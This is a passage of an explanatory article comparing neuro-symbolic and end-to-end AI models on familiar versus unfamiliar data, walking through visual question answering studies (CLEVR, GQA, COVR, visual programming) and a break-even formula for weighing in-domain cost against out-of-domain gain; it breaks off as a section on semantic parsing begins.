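# Neuro-symbolic and end-to-end models: accuracy on familiar data and generalization to unfamiliar data

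## The two kinds of system and how they are compared

Neuro-symbolic AI is a family of methods that combine neural networks, which learn from examples, with explicit symbols and rules, which a computer can apply exactly. The networks turn the input into symbols or a program, and an explicit procedure then computes the answer. The usual alternative is an end-to-end model, a single neural network that learns to map the raw input directly to the answer or action. *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes the hope that networks and rules have complementary strengths. Networks cope with noisy and partial data but often lack explicit reasoning, while rules allow sound reasoning but are brittle when information is missing.

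Researchers who compare the two often report that neuro-symbolic systems are slightly less accurate than end-to-end systems on data like their training data, but generalize better to unfamiliar data. In *Generalization Differences between End-to-End and Neuro-Symbolic Vision-Language Reasoning Systems*, Zhu, Thomason and Jia (2022) describe this pattern for questions about images.

### One question through both systems

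CLEVR (Johnson, Li and colleagues, 2016) is a collection of about a million computer-generated questions, such as "How many red cubes are there?", about 100,000 rendered pictures. Each picture contains three to ten objects. An object is a cube, sphere or cylinder, large or small, metal or rubber, in one of eight colors.

In a plain end-to-end model, one part of the network turns the pixels into a long list of numbers and another part turns the words into a second list. A final part combines the lists and gives a score to every possible answer ("0", "1", "yes", "metal" and so on), and the highest score wins. Training consists of pictures, questions and right answers; an optimizer adjusts the weights so that right answers score higher. Nothing in this procedure forces the network to find cubes, or to count. That leaves room for spurious cues, features that predict the answer in the training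 data without any lasting connection to it. Johnson and colleagues trained one network on the questions alone, with no pictures, and it still got 42% of the counting questions right. Adding simple image features barely helped. (These were 2016 networks. Two years later the best end-to-end models were answering 97 to 99% of all CLEVR questions correctly.)

The neuro-symbolic route has three stages in the system that Yi, Wu and colleagues (2018) built in *Neural-Symbolic VQA*. A recognizer, itself a neural network, outlines each object, discards any outline with a confidence below 0.9, and labels the shape, size, color and material of what remains. A second network estimates positions. The result is a table with one row per object. Meanwhile a semantic parser, a model that translates sentences into formal programs, turns the question into something like this:

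`count(filter_shape(cube, filter_color(red, scene())))`

The executor, a set of short Python functions with no learned weights, runs the program from the inside out. `scene` returns every row of the table, `filter_color` keeps the red ones, `filter_shape` keeps the cubes among those, and `count` returns how many rows are left. If the picture has seven objects, and three are red, and two of the red ones are cubes, the answer is 2.

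In the notation of Zhu and colleagues, an end-to-end model computes the answer as $f(q, I)$, one learned function of the question $q$ and the image $I$. A neuro-symbolic system learns two functions, $\psi(q)$ for the program and $\phi(I)$ for the table, and the executor runs the program on the table. This split makes mistakes easy to locate, but the executor does not correct them. If the recognizer labels one red cube purple, the executor counts correctly from the wrong table and returns 1. Li, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Super-CLEVR*, reduced this weakness by passing the recognizer's confidence along with its labels, so that the executor weighs the likelihood of a whole chain of steps instead of committing to the top label at each step.

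The split also changes what training data the builders must supply. Yi and colleagues needed 4,000 pictures with every object labeled and 270 questions with their correct programs. They could then train the parser on ordinary question-answer pairs, rewarding it whenever the executor's result was right. The system scored 99.8% on CLEVR, about a point above the best end-to-end network in their comparison, so in this case the split did not reduce accuracy on familiar data.

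Not all neuro-symbolic systems are fixed pipelines of this sort. Belle and Marcus (2026), in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, describe designs such as DeepProbLog, in which a network's outputs enter a logic program and the logic shapes the network's training. They also include language models that translate a problem into formulas for a solver or call a code interpreter, though they note a debate over whether a Python interpreter counts in the same way as a logic solver. *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey, gives the lack of a clear definition as one reason it was written. For comparing accuracy, it is useful to classify systems by whether the answer comes directly from a network or from an explicit procedure that runs on a network's output.

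### Five ways for data to be unfamiliar

For decades, researchers mostly tested a model by shuffling their data, training on one part and testing on the rest. Accuracy on such a test is called in-domain accuracy. Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022), in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, a review of 449 papers on language models, describe how scores on these random splits reached and then passed human level, while the same models failed when the test data differed from the training data. Out-of-domain accuracy is accuracy on test data that differ from the training data in some stated way. Formally, the joint distribution of inputs and answers, $p(x, y)$, differs between training and testing. In most of the comparisons relevant here, the inputs change but the rule connecting an input to its right answer stays the same.

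"Differ in some stated way" covers a lot of ground, and it helps to separate five kinds of shift.

| Shift | What differs from training | The red-cube question as a test |
|---|---|---|
| New combinations | Familiar parts occur in pairings absent from the training data | Training pictures contain red spheres and blue cubes but never a red cube |
| Greater length or size | More objects, digits or steps | Training pictures hold up to ten objects, test pictures thirty |
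| Small edits to the input | A word or phrase, sometimes one that reverses the answer | "How many cubes are not red?" |
| Changed appearance | The look of the input, with the same content underneath | The cubes have stripes, or the picture is noisy |
| A different dataset | Several things at once: image source, phrasing, answer vocabulary | Photographs, with questions that people typed |

The classic argument for symbols is that they can handle new combinations of familiar elements, an ability called compositional generalization. Johnson and colleagues built a test for it. In their training pictures, every cube was gray, blue, brown or yellow, and every cylinder was red, green, purple or cyan. In the test pictures, they swapped the two palettes. On questions asking for the color of a cube or cylinder, the accuracy of their best end-to-end network fell from 85% to 51%.

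On this test, the accuracy of Yi and colleagues' pipeline fell from 99.8% to 63.9%, below all four rival systems, including an end-to-end network called FiLM that fell from 98.3% to 78.8%. The program and the executor worked correctly, since filtering by color and then by shape works for any pairing, but the executor could not correct the recognizer's errors. The recognizer had learned to judge shape by color, which works perfectly as long as cubes are never red. When Yi and colleagues gave the shape recognizer gray-scale pictures, so that it could not use color, accuracy on the swapped palettes rose to 98.4% with no new training data from those palettes.

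Longer or larger problems are an easier kind of unfamiliar data for neuro-symbolic systems, because a rule for adding digits works for any number of digits. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) cites a neuro-symbolic method that beat neural baselines when the test moved from shorter to longer numbers in addition, and from fewer to more disks in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle.

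Which kind of system handles small edits and changed appearance better can depend on whether the question or the picture changes. Li and colleagues varied one factor at a time in pictures of toy-like vehicles. When they padded questions with redundant detail ("the large bus behind the cyan car", in a picture with only one bus), the systems that work step by step held up better. When they made the pictures visually harder, with differently colored parts and added textures, the end-to-end models held up better. Changes in appearance still cause errors in recognizers. Tiwari, Finzel and Schwalbe (2026), in *Weakly Supervised Concept Learning for Object-centric Visual Reasoning*, moved a recognizer that outputs facts such as `color(obj_i, red)` from plain solids to textured ones. Even after further training on the new pictures, it got shape right 91% of the time but color only 22%, so an executor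 counting red cubes from those facts would be relying on mostly wrong colors.

A different dataset is the least controlled kind of shift and probably the closest to ordinary use. Success on more controlled tests may not predict success on it. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, ran 204 image classifiers under 213 test conditions and found that robustness to artificial changes, such as added noise, often carried over little or not at all to natural differences between datasets. Their classifiers were not neuro-symbolic, so the finding applies here only by analogy, but it is a good reason to check which kind of shift was used to measure any reported gain.

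### A smaller drop and a higher score

A neuro-symbolic system can lose less accuracy than an end-to-end model under some shift and still be less accurate on the shifted data. In an example from Taori and colleagues, model $a$ drops 5 points, from 80% to 75%, and model $b$ drops 14, from 90% to 76%. Model $a$ is more robust in their sense, but model $b$ still gets more of the shifted cases right.

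Papers often report the drop as if it settled the question of level. The relation between them is simple enough to write down. Call the end-to-end model's in-domain lead the *in-domain cost* of going neuro-symbolic, and the neuro-symbolic system's out-of-domain lead the *out-of-domain gain*. Then

$$\text{gain} = (\text{end-to-end drop} - \text{neuro-symbolic drop}) - \text{cost}.$$

If $a$ is the neuro-symbolic system, the gain is (14 − 5) − 10, or −1 point. A smaller drop leads to a higher score only when the difference in drops exceeds the system's deficit on familiar data. Some real systems also drop less but score lower. One of the pipelines that Zhu and colleagues tested lost only 0.8 points when they swapped an object in each question, falling from 65.6% to 64.8%. The best end-to-end model lost 15.8 points but still scored higher, at 73.3%.

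Taori and colleagues handle the problem with two measures. Effective robustness is a model's accuracy on the shifted data minus what one would predict from its accuracy on the standard data, given the trend across ordinary models:

$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f)).$$

Relative robustness is the difference in accuracy on shifted data between a model with a modification and the same model without it. Effective robustness is how far a model's accuracy on shifted data exceeds what its standard accuracy predicts. A useful method is expected to score above zero on both. On one test built from video frames, networks whose training included deliberately perturbed images averaged 6.7 points of effective robustness but minus 8.5 points of relative robustness. They did better on the shifted data than their modest standard accuracy predicted, but worse than the same networks without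 that training. The out-of-domain gain corresponds to relative robustness and is the measure to use when choosing between an end-to-end model and a neuro-symbolic system.

### The break-even share

A cost on familiar cases and a gain on unfamiliar ones can be weighed against each other once one knows how often each kind of case turns up. Let $u$ be the share of unfamiliar cases in use. The neuro-symbolic system is behind by the cost on a share $1-u$ of the cases and ahead by the gain on a share $u$, so its overall lead is

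$$u \times \text{gain} - (1-u) \times \text{cost}.$$

If both numbers are positive, the lead is positive whenever

$$u > \frac{\text{cost}}{\text{cost} + \text{gain}}.$$

The right-hand side is the break-even share of unfamiliar cases. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the end-to-end model scores 95% on familiar cases and 60% on unfamiliar ones, and the neuro-symbolic system scores 90% and 80%. The neuro-symbolic system is then 5 points worse on familiar cases and 20 points better on unfamiliar ones, so the break-even share is 5/25, or 20%. At that share, both systems are right 88% of the time. With 10% unfamiliar cases, the end-to-end model is more accurate, at 91.5% to 89%, and with 40%, the neuro-symbolic system is, at 86% to 81%.

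If the neuro-symbolic system is less accurate on both familiar and unfamiliar cases, no mix of the two favors it. If it is at least as accurate on familiar cases and more accurate on unfamiliar ones, it wins at every mix that includes unfamiliar cases. In the swapped-palette test, the usual roles were reversed. The original pipeline of Yi and colleagues beat FiLM by 1.5 points on familiar pictures but lost to it by 14.9 on unfamiliar ones, so FiLM is more accurate overall once about 9% of the pictures have the new palettes. The gray-scale version of the pipeline beats FiLM on both, so there is no trade-off.

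The formula needs an accurate gain, and a gain measured on one kind of shift applies only to that kind. If half the unfamiliar cases are new combinations with a gain of 20 points, and the other half have a changed appearance with a gain of minus 10, the average gain is 5 points and the break-even share rises from 20% to 50%. The formula also treats all errors as equally bad. Finally, $u$ has to be measured where the system will be used, because benchmark makers choose their own proportion of unfamiliar cases.

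Researchers disagree about how well a general gain from neuro-symbolic methods has been established. Marra and colleagues, reporting on an October 2026 workshop of the French research agency CNRS, still consider it a hypothesis that explicit rules and reusable parts help with unfamiliar combinations. They see "encouraging results" in structured settings and want tests of when the benefit appears and how it depends on whether the rules still hold in the new setting. Belle and Marcus go further, listing trouble with changed data among the perhaps irreparable limits of purely neural models. However, in *Grounding vs. Compositionality*, Shahid and Rothe (2026) found that a neuro-symbolic model trained only to tie symbols to their meanings failed to generalize to new entities, relations and combinations of rules.

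## Answering questions about photographs

A neuro-symbolic system that is almost perfect on rendered shapes can do badly on photographs. Li and colleagues tested the same systems on rendered vehicles and on photographs. On the rendered vehicles, NS-VQA, the pipeline of Yi and colleagues, scored 92.8%, and mDETR, an end-to-end model pretrained on 1.3 million pairs of images and texts, scored 82.4%. On GQA, a collection of questions about real photographs, mDETR did better, with 61.7% to NS-VQA's 39.6%. Another neuro-symbolic system, the Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner (NS-CL), scored 56.1% on GQA. Like NS-VQA, it runs programs, but over learned numerical representations of the objects instead of fixed labels. It learns what a word like "red" refers to from question-answer pairs.

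The fullest comparison on photographs is by Zhu and colleagues (2022). Their models are several generations old, so the study now matters mainly as history. It still deserves a close look because the neuro-symbolic models showed large gains, large losses and some outright failures, and Zhu and colleagues traced many of these results to a particular component.

### The systems and the questions

The questions came from three collections. GQA has 943,000 template-generated training questions, each about a single photograph. VQA has 440,000 training questions that people wrote. COVR, also generated from templates, asks about one to five photographs at a time, for example "How many images have 2 bottles?"

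The four end-to-end models, LXMERT, ViLBERT, VinVL and VisualBERT, were all pretrained on images paired with text. VinVL and VisualBERT process words and image features together from the start, while LXMERT and ViLBERT process them separately and combine them later. All four take one image at a time, so for COVR, Zhu and colleagues paired the question with each photograph in turn and passed the resulting representations to a small additional network that chose the answer. They trained each model together with this additional network.

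The neuro-symbolic pipeline had the same three stages as NS-VQA but used a scene graph instead of the table of objects. A scene graph represents a picture as a network in which each node is an object with its attributes and each link is a relation, such as "on" or "holding". One neural network detected the objects and predicted the relations. A language model (T5, BART and GPT-2 were each tried) served as the semantic parser.

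Even this simple division needed a fix, because a question may mention a "bird" when the graph contains a node named "parrot". Such mismatches affected 9.5% of GQA's validation questions. Zhu and colleagues resolved nearly all of them with a dictionary, built from the training data, that listed which node names each word had matched.

They also ran every program on scene graphs that annotators had made. The difference between the two scores shows how much accuracy the pipeline loses to errors in reading the picture.

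### Swapping an object in the question

A contrast set is a test made by slightly changing existing test questions, often in a way that changes the right answer. The contrast set for GQA replaces an object named in the question with another and leaves the picture unchanged.

| System | Original questions (%) | Object swapped (%) | With true scene graphs: original, swapped (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LXMERT | 83.9 | 66.5 | |
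| ViLBERT | 83.5 | 68.2 | |
| VinVL | 89.1 | 73.3 | |
| Pipeline with BART | 65.6 | 64.8 | 78.1, 78.8 |
| Pipeline with GPT-2 | 71.8 | 71.9 | 80.4, 82.3 |
| Pipeline with T5 | 74.3 | 74.1 | 85.1, 85.0 |

The end-to-end models lost 15 to 17 points after a change that would hardly trouble a person, while the pipelines lost almost nothing. But the best pipeline was 14.8 points behind VinVL on the original questions, a larger gap than Zhu and colleagues suggest when they sum up neuro-symbolic results on familiar data as "usually slightly worse". It was only 0.8 points ahead on the swapped questions, so it would be more accurate overall only if more than about 95% of the questions (14.8/15.6) were swapped.

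Most of that loss comes from perception. With true scene graphs, the T5 pipeline scored 85.1% on the original questions, recovering 10.8 of the 14.8 points lost. It would also have beaten VinVL by 11.7 points on the swapped questions, and the break-even share would have been about 25%. The scene graph generator, rather than the parser or the executor, made the trade-off unattractive.

The size of the drop is uncertain for another reason. A score of 89.1% is very high for GQA, where mDETR got 61.7% on a different set of test questions. Part of the difference is probably that the contrast set's questions are easier, since the pipelines score well on them too. But Zhu and colleagues downloaded VinVL and ViLBERT already trained for GQA. If that training included validation questions, these models' original scores are inflated, and so is the 14.8-point drop.

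Li and colleagues removed redundant details from GQA questions, the reverse of the padding they had added to their vehicle questions. When all the redundant details were removed, mDETR lost 14.6 points, NS-VQA 7.0 and NS-CL 2.6. NS-CL went from 5.5 points behind mDETR to 6.4 ahead, so the two would break even on a test where about 46% of the questions were edited this way. NS-VQA was still far behind, at roughly 33% to mDETR's 47%. The neuro-symbolic systems' smaller drop therefore recurs with other models and another kind of edit, but it gives a higher score only when the system started fairly close to its end-to-end rival.

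### Asking about one photograph at a time

The segment-combine test, which Zhu and colleagues invented for COVR, checks whether a model's answers about several photographs are consistent. For example, a model might answer the question "How many images have 2 bottles?" for a set of five photographs. It then answers the same question five more times, each time with a different one of the original photographs and four unrelated ones. The sum of these five answers should equal the original answer. For yes/no questions about whether enough photographs meet a condition, the test combines the answers with a logical "or" instead.

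On counting questions, VisualBERT's accuracy fell from 55.8% to 44.6% and ViLBERT's from 52.4% to 40.1%. On yes/no questions, VisualBERT's fell from 72.1% to 52.5% and ViLBERT's from 73.6% to 55.7%. The T5 pipeline's accuracy barely changed, staying at 49.0% on counting questions and going from 70.9% to 70.8% on yes/no questions.

VisualBERT answered "no" to 93% of the yes/no questions in the new arrangement. COVR's training data mixed relevant and distracting photographs, and Zhu and colleagues conclude that the end-to-end models had learned to answer "no" or "0" when many of the photographs were irrelevant. This spurious cue exists only when a question comes with several photographs.

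The pipeline's stability is less impressive than it looks, because its program examines each photograph's scene graph separately and then counts, so asking about the photographs one by one changes almost nothing in the computation. Still, this stability would be useful for searching a large photo library, where most pictures are irrelevant to any given question. How useful it is depends on the type of question. The break-even share is 61% for counting questions, where the pipeline loses 6.8 points and gains 4.4, and 15% for yes/no questions, where it loses 2.7 and gains 15.1.

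### Rewording the quantifier

Zhu and colleagues made contrast sets for COVR by replacing words such as "at least", "no" and "all" in its questions. Some replacements kept the meaning and others reversed it. They then retrained the systems with up to five of the reworded questions added to the training data.

| Change to the question | VisualBERT (%) | T5 pipeline (%) | VisualBERT, five examples added (%) | T5 pipeline, five examples added (%) |
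|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting: "at least" to "no less than" | 54.0 | 21.5 | 56.3 | 39.2 |
| Yes/no: "at least" to "no less than" | 68.3 | 48.4 | 78.7 | 69.8 |
| Yes/no: "at least" to "less than" (reversed) | 21.1 | 52.9 | 45.5 | 70.7 |
| "all" to "either none or only some" (reversed) | 36.2 | 57.5 | 56.0 | 73.9 |
| "some" to "none of the" (reversed) | 67.8 | 75.5 | 66.3 | 75.9 |
| "no" to "at least one" (reversed) | 83.9 | 53.9 | 84.6 | 71.3 |

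When "at least" became "less than", the end-to-end models gave the same answer as before 96.3% of the time. On yes/no questions, where the change reverses the correct answer, repeating the old answer leads to a score far below chance. This insensitivity to the quantifier also explains why VisualBERT handled "no less than" so well in counting questions, since mostly ignoring the quantifier does not lower accuracy when the new one means the same as the old one. Zhu and colleagues suggest that end-to-end models can handle a change of quantifier when both forms are common in training, as "no" and "some" are, but fail when one is rare.

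The pipeline had the opposite problem. Its parser often wrote a wrong program when a question contained a phrase it had not learned. With BART as the parser, accuracy on counting questions fell from 48.9% to 23.7% when "no less than" replaced "at least". Even with true scene graphs, the T5 version fell from 100% to 39.4%, so nearly all of this failure is in the language half of the system. The pipeline did worst relative to VisualBERT on this paraphrase, which is arguably the mildest of all these edits because it leaves the meaning intact.

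Some of the pipeline's wins also do not show that it understood a new phrase. For example, it scored 52.9% on "less than", which is 32 points higher than VisualBERT but about what random guessing would score on a yes/no question.

The few-shot results are better evidence for the neuro-symbolic design. With five added examples, the pipeline reached 70.7% on "less than", and 91.5% with true scene graphs, while VisualBERT was still at 45.5%. Only the pipeline's parser needed retraining. However, the pipeline remained 17 points behind VisualBERT on counting with "no less than". This fix also requires someone to notice the failing phrase and supply the correct programs for it, which is easy on a benchmark but harder when users can type anything.

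### Question types missing from training

COVR tests compositional generalization by leaving some kinds of question out of the training data. A system might be trained on "What is the child sitting on?" and "Is the child sitting on a swing?" and then tested on "Is the child sitting on a branch or a swing?"

The pipeline could not do this with COVR's original program language. Answering the test question requires an operation named `choose_name`, which appears in none of the training programs, so the parser had no examples from which to learn it. With the original language, the pipeline scored 0.0% on all three tests that held out an entire question template.

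Zhu and colleagues redesigned the language to separate each operation's name from its type, so `choose_name(branch, swing)` became `choose(name, branch, swing)`. The parser could then learn `choose` from questions about attributes and `name` from questions about what something is, and combine them. By merging operations this way and dropping redundant ones, they cut the language from 33 operations to 17 (18 in their appendix).

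| Held-out template | VisualBERT (%) | Pipeline, new language (%) | Pipeline, original language (%) | Question text only, familiar data (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose between two objects | 1.6 | 46.2 | 0.0 | 52.0 |
| Do all these objects share an attribute? | 71.2 | 44.8 | 0.0 | 50.4 |
| Does this object have an attribute? | 0.0 | 24.9 | 0.0 | 49.6 |

The pipeline could thus handle new templates because people had rearranged the symbols, knowing what kind of novelty the test would contain. The right-hand column gives the accuracy of a model that was trained on such questions and answers from the question alone, without the picture. The pipeline scored lower than this model on all three templates, which is a further reason for caution. True scene graphs did not help much, with scores of 50.9%, 48.4% and 34.4%, so the parser was still producing many wrong programs.

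VisualBERT's near-zero scores are so far below chance that it was probably giving the wrong kind of answer. It scored 71.2% on the middle row because those questions are worded much like some that stayed in the training data. For example, "Do all cats that are on a floor have the same color?" reads much like a question about whether two particular dogs, one in grass and one in water, match in color. Zhu and colleagues found that one of their end-to-end models, ViLBERT, represents the two templates similarly, although the templates have quite different programs. An end-to-end model benefits when new questions are worded like old ones, while a parser benefits when their programs share parts, and questions can be similar in one way but not the other.

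COVR also has milder tests that hold out a combination of properties but not question templates. On these, the pipeline beat VisualBERT by 12.2, 2.0 and 1.7 points. On the test that holds out questions involving both a count and an attribute, the pipeline was also more accurate on familiar data, at 72.4% to 62.6%. Zhu and colleagues write that the pipeline is always less accurate on familiar data, but their table includes this exception. VisualBERT's 62.6% also appears in the table for a different test, so one of the two entries may be a copying error. If it is not, the pipeline generalized better on this test without losing accuracy on familiar data.

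### Moving to another dataset

The pipeline did worst when Zhu and colleagues trained it on GQA and tested it on VQA, using only questions whose answers occur in both datasets.

| Training and test data | LXMERT, yes/no (%) | Pipeline, yes/no (%) | LXMERT, open (%) | Pipeline, open (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GQA to GQA | 90.6 | 78.6 | 81.8 | 60.1 |
| GQA to VQA | 86.4 | 52.0 | 78.7 | 8.3 |

On open questions, whose answers are words or phrases other than yes or no, the pipeline was 22 points behind LXMERT on the familiar dataset and 70 points behind on the new one. LXMERT would therefore score higher on any mix of open questions from the two datasets.

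In a hand check of 40 VQA questions, the parser trained on GQA wrote a correct program for more than three quarters. But the executor often could not run the programs, because they named objects that were missing from the scene graph. For example, a program might select a "mattress" when the graph labels the same object a "bed". Among programs for open questions, about 5% named a missing object on GQA, compared with 80% on VQA. Sometimes the detector had missed the object because the photographs looked different from those it was trained on. The dictionary that worked well on GQA did not cover words that never occurred there.

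Missing operations were a smaller problem, affecting fewer than 10% of the questions checked by hand. These questions usually required common sense, as in "Why is the man on the street?" The comparison was lenient here because Zhu and colleagues excluded VQA's counting questions, about 13% of the dataset, which a parser trained on GQA cannot handle.

LXMERT was pretrained on images and text that covered a wider range of material than GQA, while the names in the scene graphs came from GQA's annotations. This gave LXMERT an advantage that has little to do with being end-to-end. The pipeline could not train on VQA, which has no programs or scene graphs to learn from. A fairer test would give both systems the same broad pretraining.

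### When a language model writes the program

Newer systems come close to that test. In visual programming, a general language model writes a short program for each question, and the program calls pretrained vision models. No one has to train a parser or fix a list of object names in advance. VisProg and ViperGPT, both from 2023, are the best-known examples.

*Enhancing Visual Programming for Visual Reasoning via Probabilistic Graphs* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how VisProg works. When the question is whether a picture shows a plastic laptop or a plastic chair, the program runs a detector to find the laptop, cuts out that part of the picture, and uses a vision-language model to determine whether the laptop is plastic. It does the same for the chair, then joins the two answers with "or". A vision-language model takes images and text and produces text, so it could also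 have answered the original question by itself. The same network can therefore be the end-to-end model in one condition and a component of the neuro-symbolic system in the other, which allows a cleaner comparison than was possible in 2022.

*NePTune* (Kamali and Kordjamshidi, 2025) and *Can VLMs Reason Robustly?* (Chen, Vergari and Zhao, 2026) also compare the same vision-language model in both roles on familiar and less familiar images. The gain appears in all three studies, though its size varies greatly. The loss is less consistent and sometimes disappears.

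| Study and data | Familiar: direct, with programs (%) | Unfamiliar: direct, with programs (%) | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues: GQA, then Open Images | 64.6, 58.0 | 42.7, 44.7 | 77% |
| Kamali and Kordjamshidi: photographs, then game images | 76.1, 71.6 | 7.0, 69.7 | 7% |
| Chen and colleagues: three shapes, then seven | 100.0, 96.0 | 57.8, 92.2 | 10% |
| Chen and colleagues, recognizer also trained | 100.0, 100.0 | 57.8, 97.4 | No cost |

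The top row is the closest modern equivalent of the GQA-to-VQA test, and the result has changed sign. Wan and colleagues trained the same two-billion-parameter model, InternVL1.5, on GQA in two ways. In one, it learned to answer whole questions. In the other, it learned inside VisProg's programs. The obstacle to the second kind of training is that a program commits to one box and one answer at each step, which leaves no gradient for an optimizer to follow. Their solution is to keep all the candidates and weigh them by probability. If the detector gives probability $g_k$ to the $k$-th candidate box for an object, and the model gives probability $f_j(I_k)$ to answer $j$ when shown the contents $I_k$ of that box, then

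$$P(\text{answer } j) = \sum_k f_j(I_k)\, g_k.$$

The same arithmetic applies to "and", "or" and "not", so training can use an error in the final answer to adjust the vision models that contributed to it. In the laptop example, the untrained model gave "no" a probability of 0.69 and "yes" 0.30, and the program returned the wrong answer. After training, the model gave "yes" a probability of 0.99.

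Part of the 2-point gain on Open Images comes from using programs at test time and part from training with them. When Wan and colleagues trained the model on whole questions before putting it into VisProg, it scored 43.5%, between the other two scores. They attribute the gain to smaller questions and cropped pictures differing less between datasets than the originals do. For example, a model that has learned to answer "What is the person wearing?" is well prepared for "What is the woman wearing?" This explanation is plausible, but the effect is small, and they measured it with only one small model. Training the programs' vision model on Open Images itself raised accuracy by far more, from 40.6% to 85.1%.

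The much larger gain on game images comes from a different task. The system gets a phrase and must draw a box around the object that the phrase describes, first in ordinary photographs and then in scenes from a video game. Kamali and Kordjamshidi's system, NePTune, uses a language model to write a Python program and a detector to propose boxes. The vision-language model then answers small questions about each box, such as "Is the object in the red bounding box brown?", and the program uses the probability of "Yes" as a score. For "brown dog", the program takes the lower of the "brown" and "dog" scores. A doubtful label lowers a box's score without ruling the box out, the same remedy that Li and colleagues applied to NS-VQA.

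Without further training, the eight-billion-parameter InternVL2.5 scored 76.1% on photographs but 7.0% on game images when used alone. With programs, it scored 71.6% on photographs and 69.7% on game images. Adding a verification step raised the photograph score to 78.1%, above what the model scored alone. Two other vision-language models' accuracy also dropped sharply on the game images when they were used directly, but reached 56% and 69% with programs.

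The 63-point gain reflects the weakness of these particular end-to-end models as much as the strength of programs. Florence-2, an end-to-end model that specializes in such tasks, scored 71.7% on the photographs and 58.7% on the game images. The gain over Florence-2 is 11 points. Some of the difference may also be due to the separate detector that gives NePTune its candidate boxes, since the vision-language model working alone must locate the object itself. Programs do not guarantee high accuracy. ViperGPT, which also uses them but commits to a definite decision at each step, scored 1.4% on the game images.

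Chen and colleagues varied the number of simple colored shapes in a picture and asked whether all objects of the same shape have the same color. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model, on pictures with three objects. It became almost perfect on these, but its accuracy fell to 57.8% with seven objects. In their neuro-symbolic system, the same model only names the shapes and colors, and a logic circuit applies the rule. They then also trained the model to name objects in three-object pictures. This better perception removed the system's accuracy disadvantage on familiar pictures, as true scene graphs had in 2022, and the system was 97.4% accurate with seven objects.

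The result depends on the model and the rule, however. InternVL3.5-8B, trained directly on three-object pictures, scored 97.7% with seven objects, barely below the neuro-symbolic version's 98.0%. On another rule, whether a row of handwritten zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones, the directly trained model scored 53.6% with seven digits, which is close to guessing, and the neuro-symbolic version scored 87.4%.

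These are drawings and digits, and Chen and colleagues wrote the rules themselves. When they had a seven-billion-parameter language model write the shape rule as a formula from a description, its valid formulas agreed with the correct one on only 45% of possible inputs. They also tried a more realistic driving task, in which the system must identify safe maneuvers from a dashboard camera image. Their neuro-symbolic system was again the most accurate on both familiar and unfamiliar images. But even after training, the recognizer got every relevant object right in only 37% of familiar images and 32% of unfamiliar ones.

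### Human wording and stronger models

Language models have largely fixed the trouble neuro-symbolic systems had with paraphrased questions. Kamali and Kordjamshidi tested LEFT and NeSyCoCo, two neuro-symbolic systems that use older, special-purpose program languages and score over 99% on CLEVR's template questions. On questions that people had written about CLEVR pictures, both scored about 56%, far below the 81.7% of an end-to-end model trained for the task. NePTune, which uses Python programs, scored 87.7%, slightly above the 86.0% of its own vision-language model alone. One reason NePTune did better than the two older systems is that language models write Python better than they write special-purpose languages. On a sample of these questions, 97% of NePTune's programs ran without an error, compared with 64% of LEFT's and 70% of NeSyCoCo's.

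A program can run and still be wrong. In one example from *No Labels, No Problem* (2025), the language model Qwen3-8B wrote a program that ignored the word "below" in a question about a shelf below a sink. But wrong programs no longer seem to be the main source of errors. Wan and colleagues inspected 100 VisProg examples from each of three datasets and traced most errors to the vision models and very few to the programs.

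Programs don't help with every question, either. On CLEVR's template questions, NePTune raised InternVL2.5's accuracy on counting from 74.6% to 87.1%, but lowered its accuracy on comparisons of attributes, such as whether two objects have the same shape, from 98.6% to 91.9%. With Qwen2-VL-7B in place of InternVL2.5, programs lowered overall accuracy by 11 points. The vision-language model was already good at these questions, and splitting them up added chances for error.

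Most of these comparisons use small models, but *Synthesizing Visual Concepts as Vision-Language Programs* (Wüst, Stammer and colleagues, 2026) includes GPT-5. The task is to find the rule that separates two groups of pictures, such as "contains candles and a birthday cake", and apply it to new pictures. A vision-language model lists the objects, properties and actions it finds, and a search procedure then looks for a short program that uses those symbols and fits the labeled examples. The test pictures follow the same rule as the examples, so the results are evidence about accuracy on familiar data, not about generalization to unfamiliar data.

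Across five open models and four sets of photographs, the programs were more accurate than direct prompting in 15 of 20 comparisons. Several of the losses were on a dataset where Wüst and colleagues found many wrong labels. A program that fits wrong labels exactly will fail on new pictures, whereas a loosely worded rule can still work. On COCOLogic, a set of photographs with more complicated logical rules, GPT-5 scored 78.5% when it reasoned at length and 81.8% when a version without extended reasoning supplied the symbols for a program, using less than a sixth of the tokens. Combining extended reasoning with a program gave 84.3%. For Qwen3-VL, extended reasoning scored 81.8% and the program 78.8%. Each figure comes from a single run on ten rules, so differences of three points mean little, but there is no sign of the 15-point deficit of 2022.

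Stronger models still lose accuracy when they have to read the picture themselves. *ComplexityWorld* (2026), a benchmark of visual problems with checkable answers, includes a modern counterpart of the true-scene-graph test. Models attempted the same 234 problems once from the image and once from a written record of its contents that did not give away the answer. With the record, accuracy rose by 40.6 points for Qwen3.7-Plus and by 21.4 points, to 93.6%, for GPT-5.6-Sol. The problems were puzzles, not photographs, and the models worked out the answers from the record themselves, without an executor. Given a correct record, an exact executor could add at most 6.4 points to GPT-5.6-Sol's accuracy, so most of what a neuro-symbolic system could gain over it on such problems would have to come from reading the picture better.

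## Translating questions into formal queries

Semantic parsing turns a sentence into a formal query or a sequence of commands, which researchers can score directly. It involves no images, so it avoids the errors in reading the picture that were common in the comparisons on photographs. Because the query is the output, the division between the two kinds of system also changes. T5, the language model that served as the parser in the best pipeline of Zhu and colleagues, counts as end-to-end here because a single network writes the whole query. In the neuro-symbolic systems, a network only scores grammar rules or labels words, and a fixed procedure assembles the query.

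### Artificial commands and real questions

SCAN, which Lake and Baroni published in 2018, pairs about 20,000 artificial commands with the actions they stand for. For example, "jump twice and turn left" becomes `JUMP JUMP LTURN`. A grammar of 20 rules produced all the commands from about 20 words. In SCAN's length split, the test examples are longer than the training examples.

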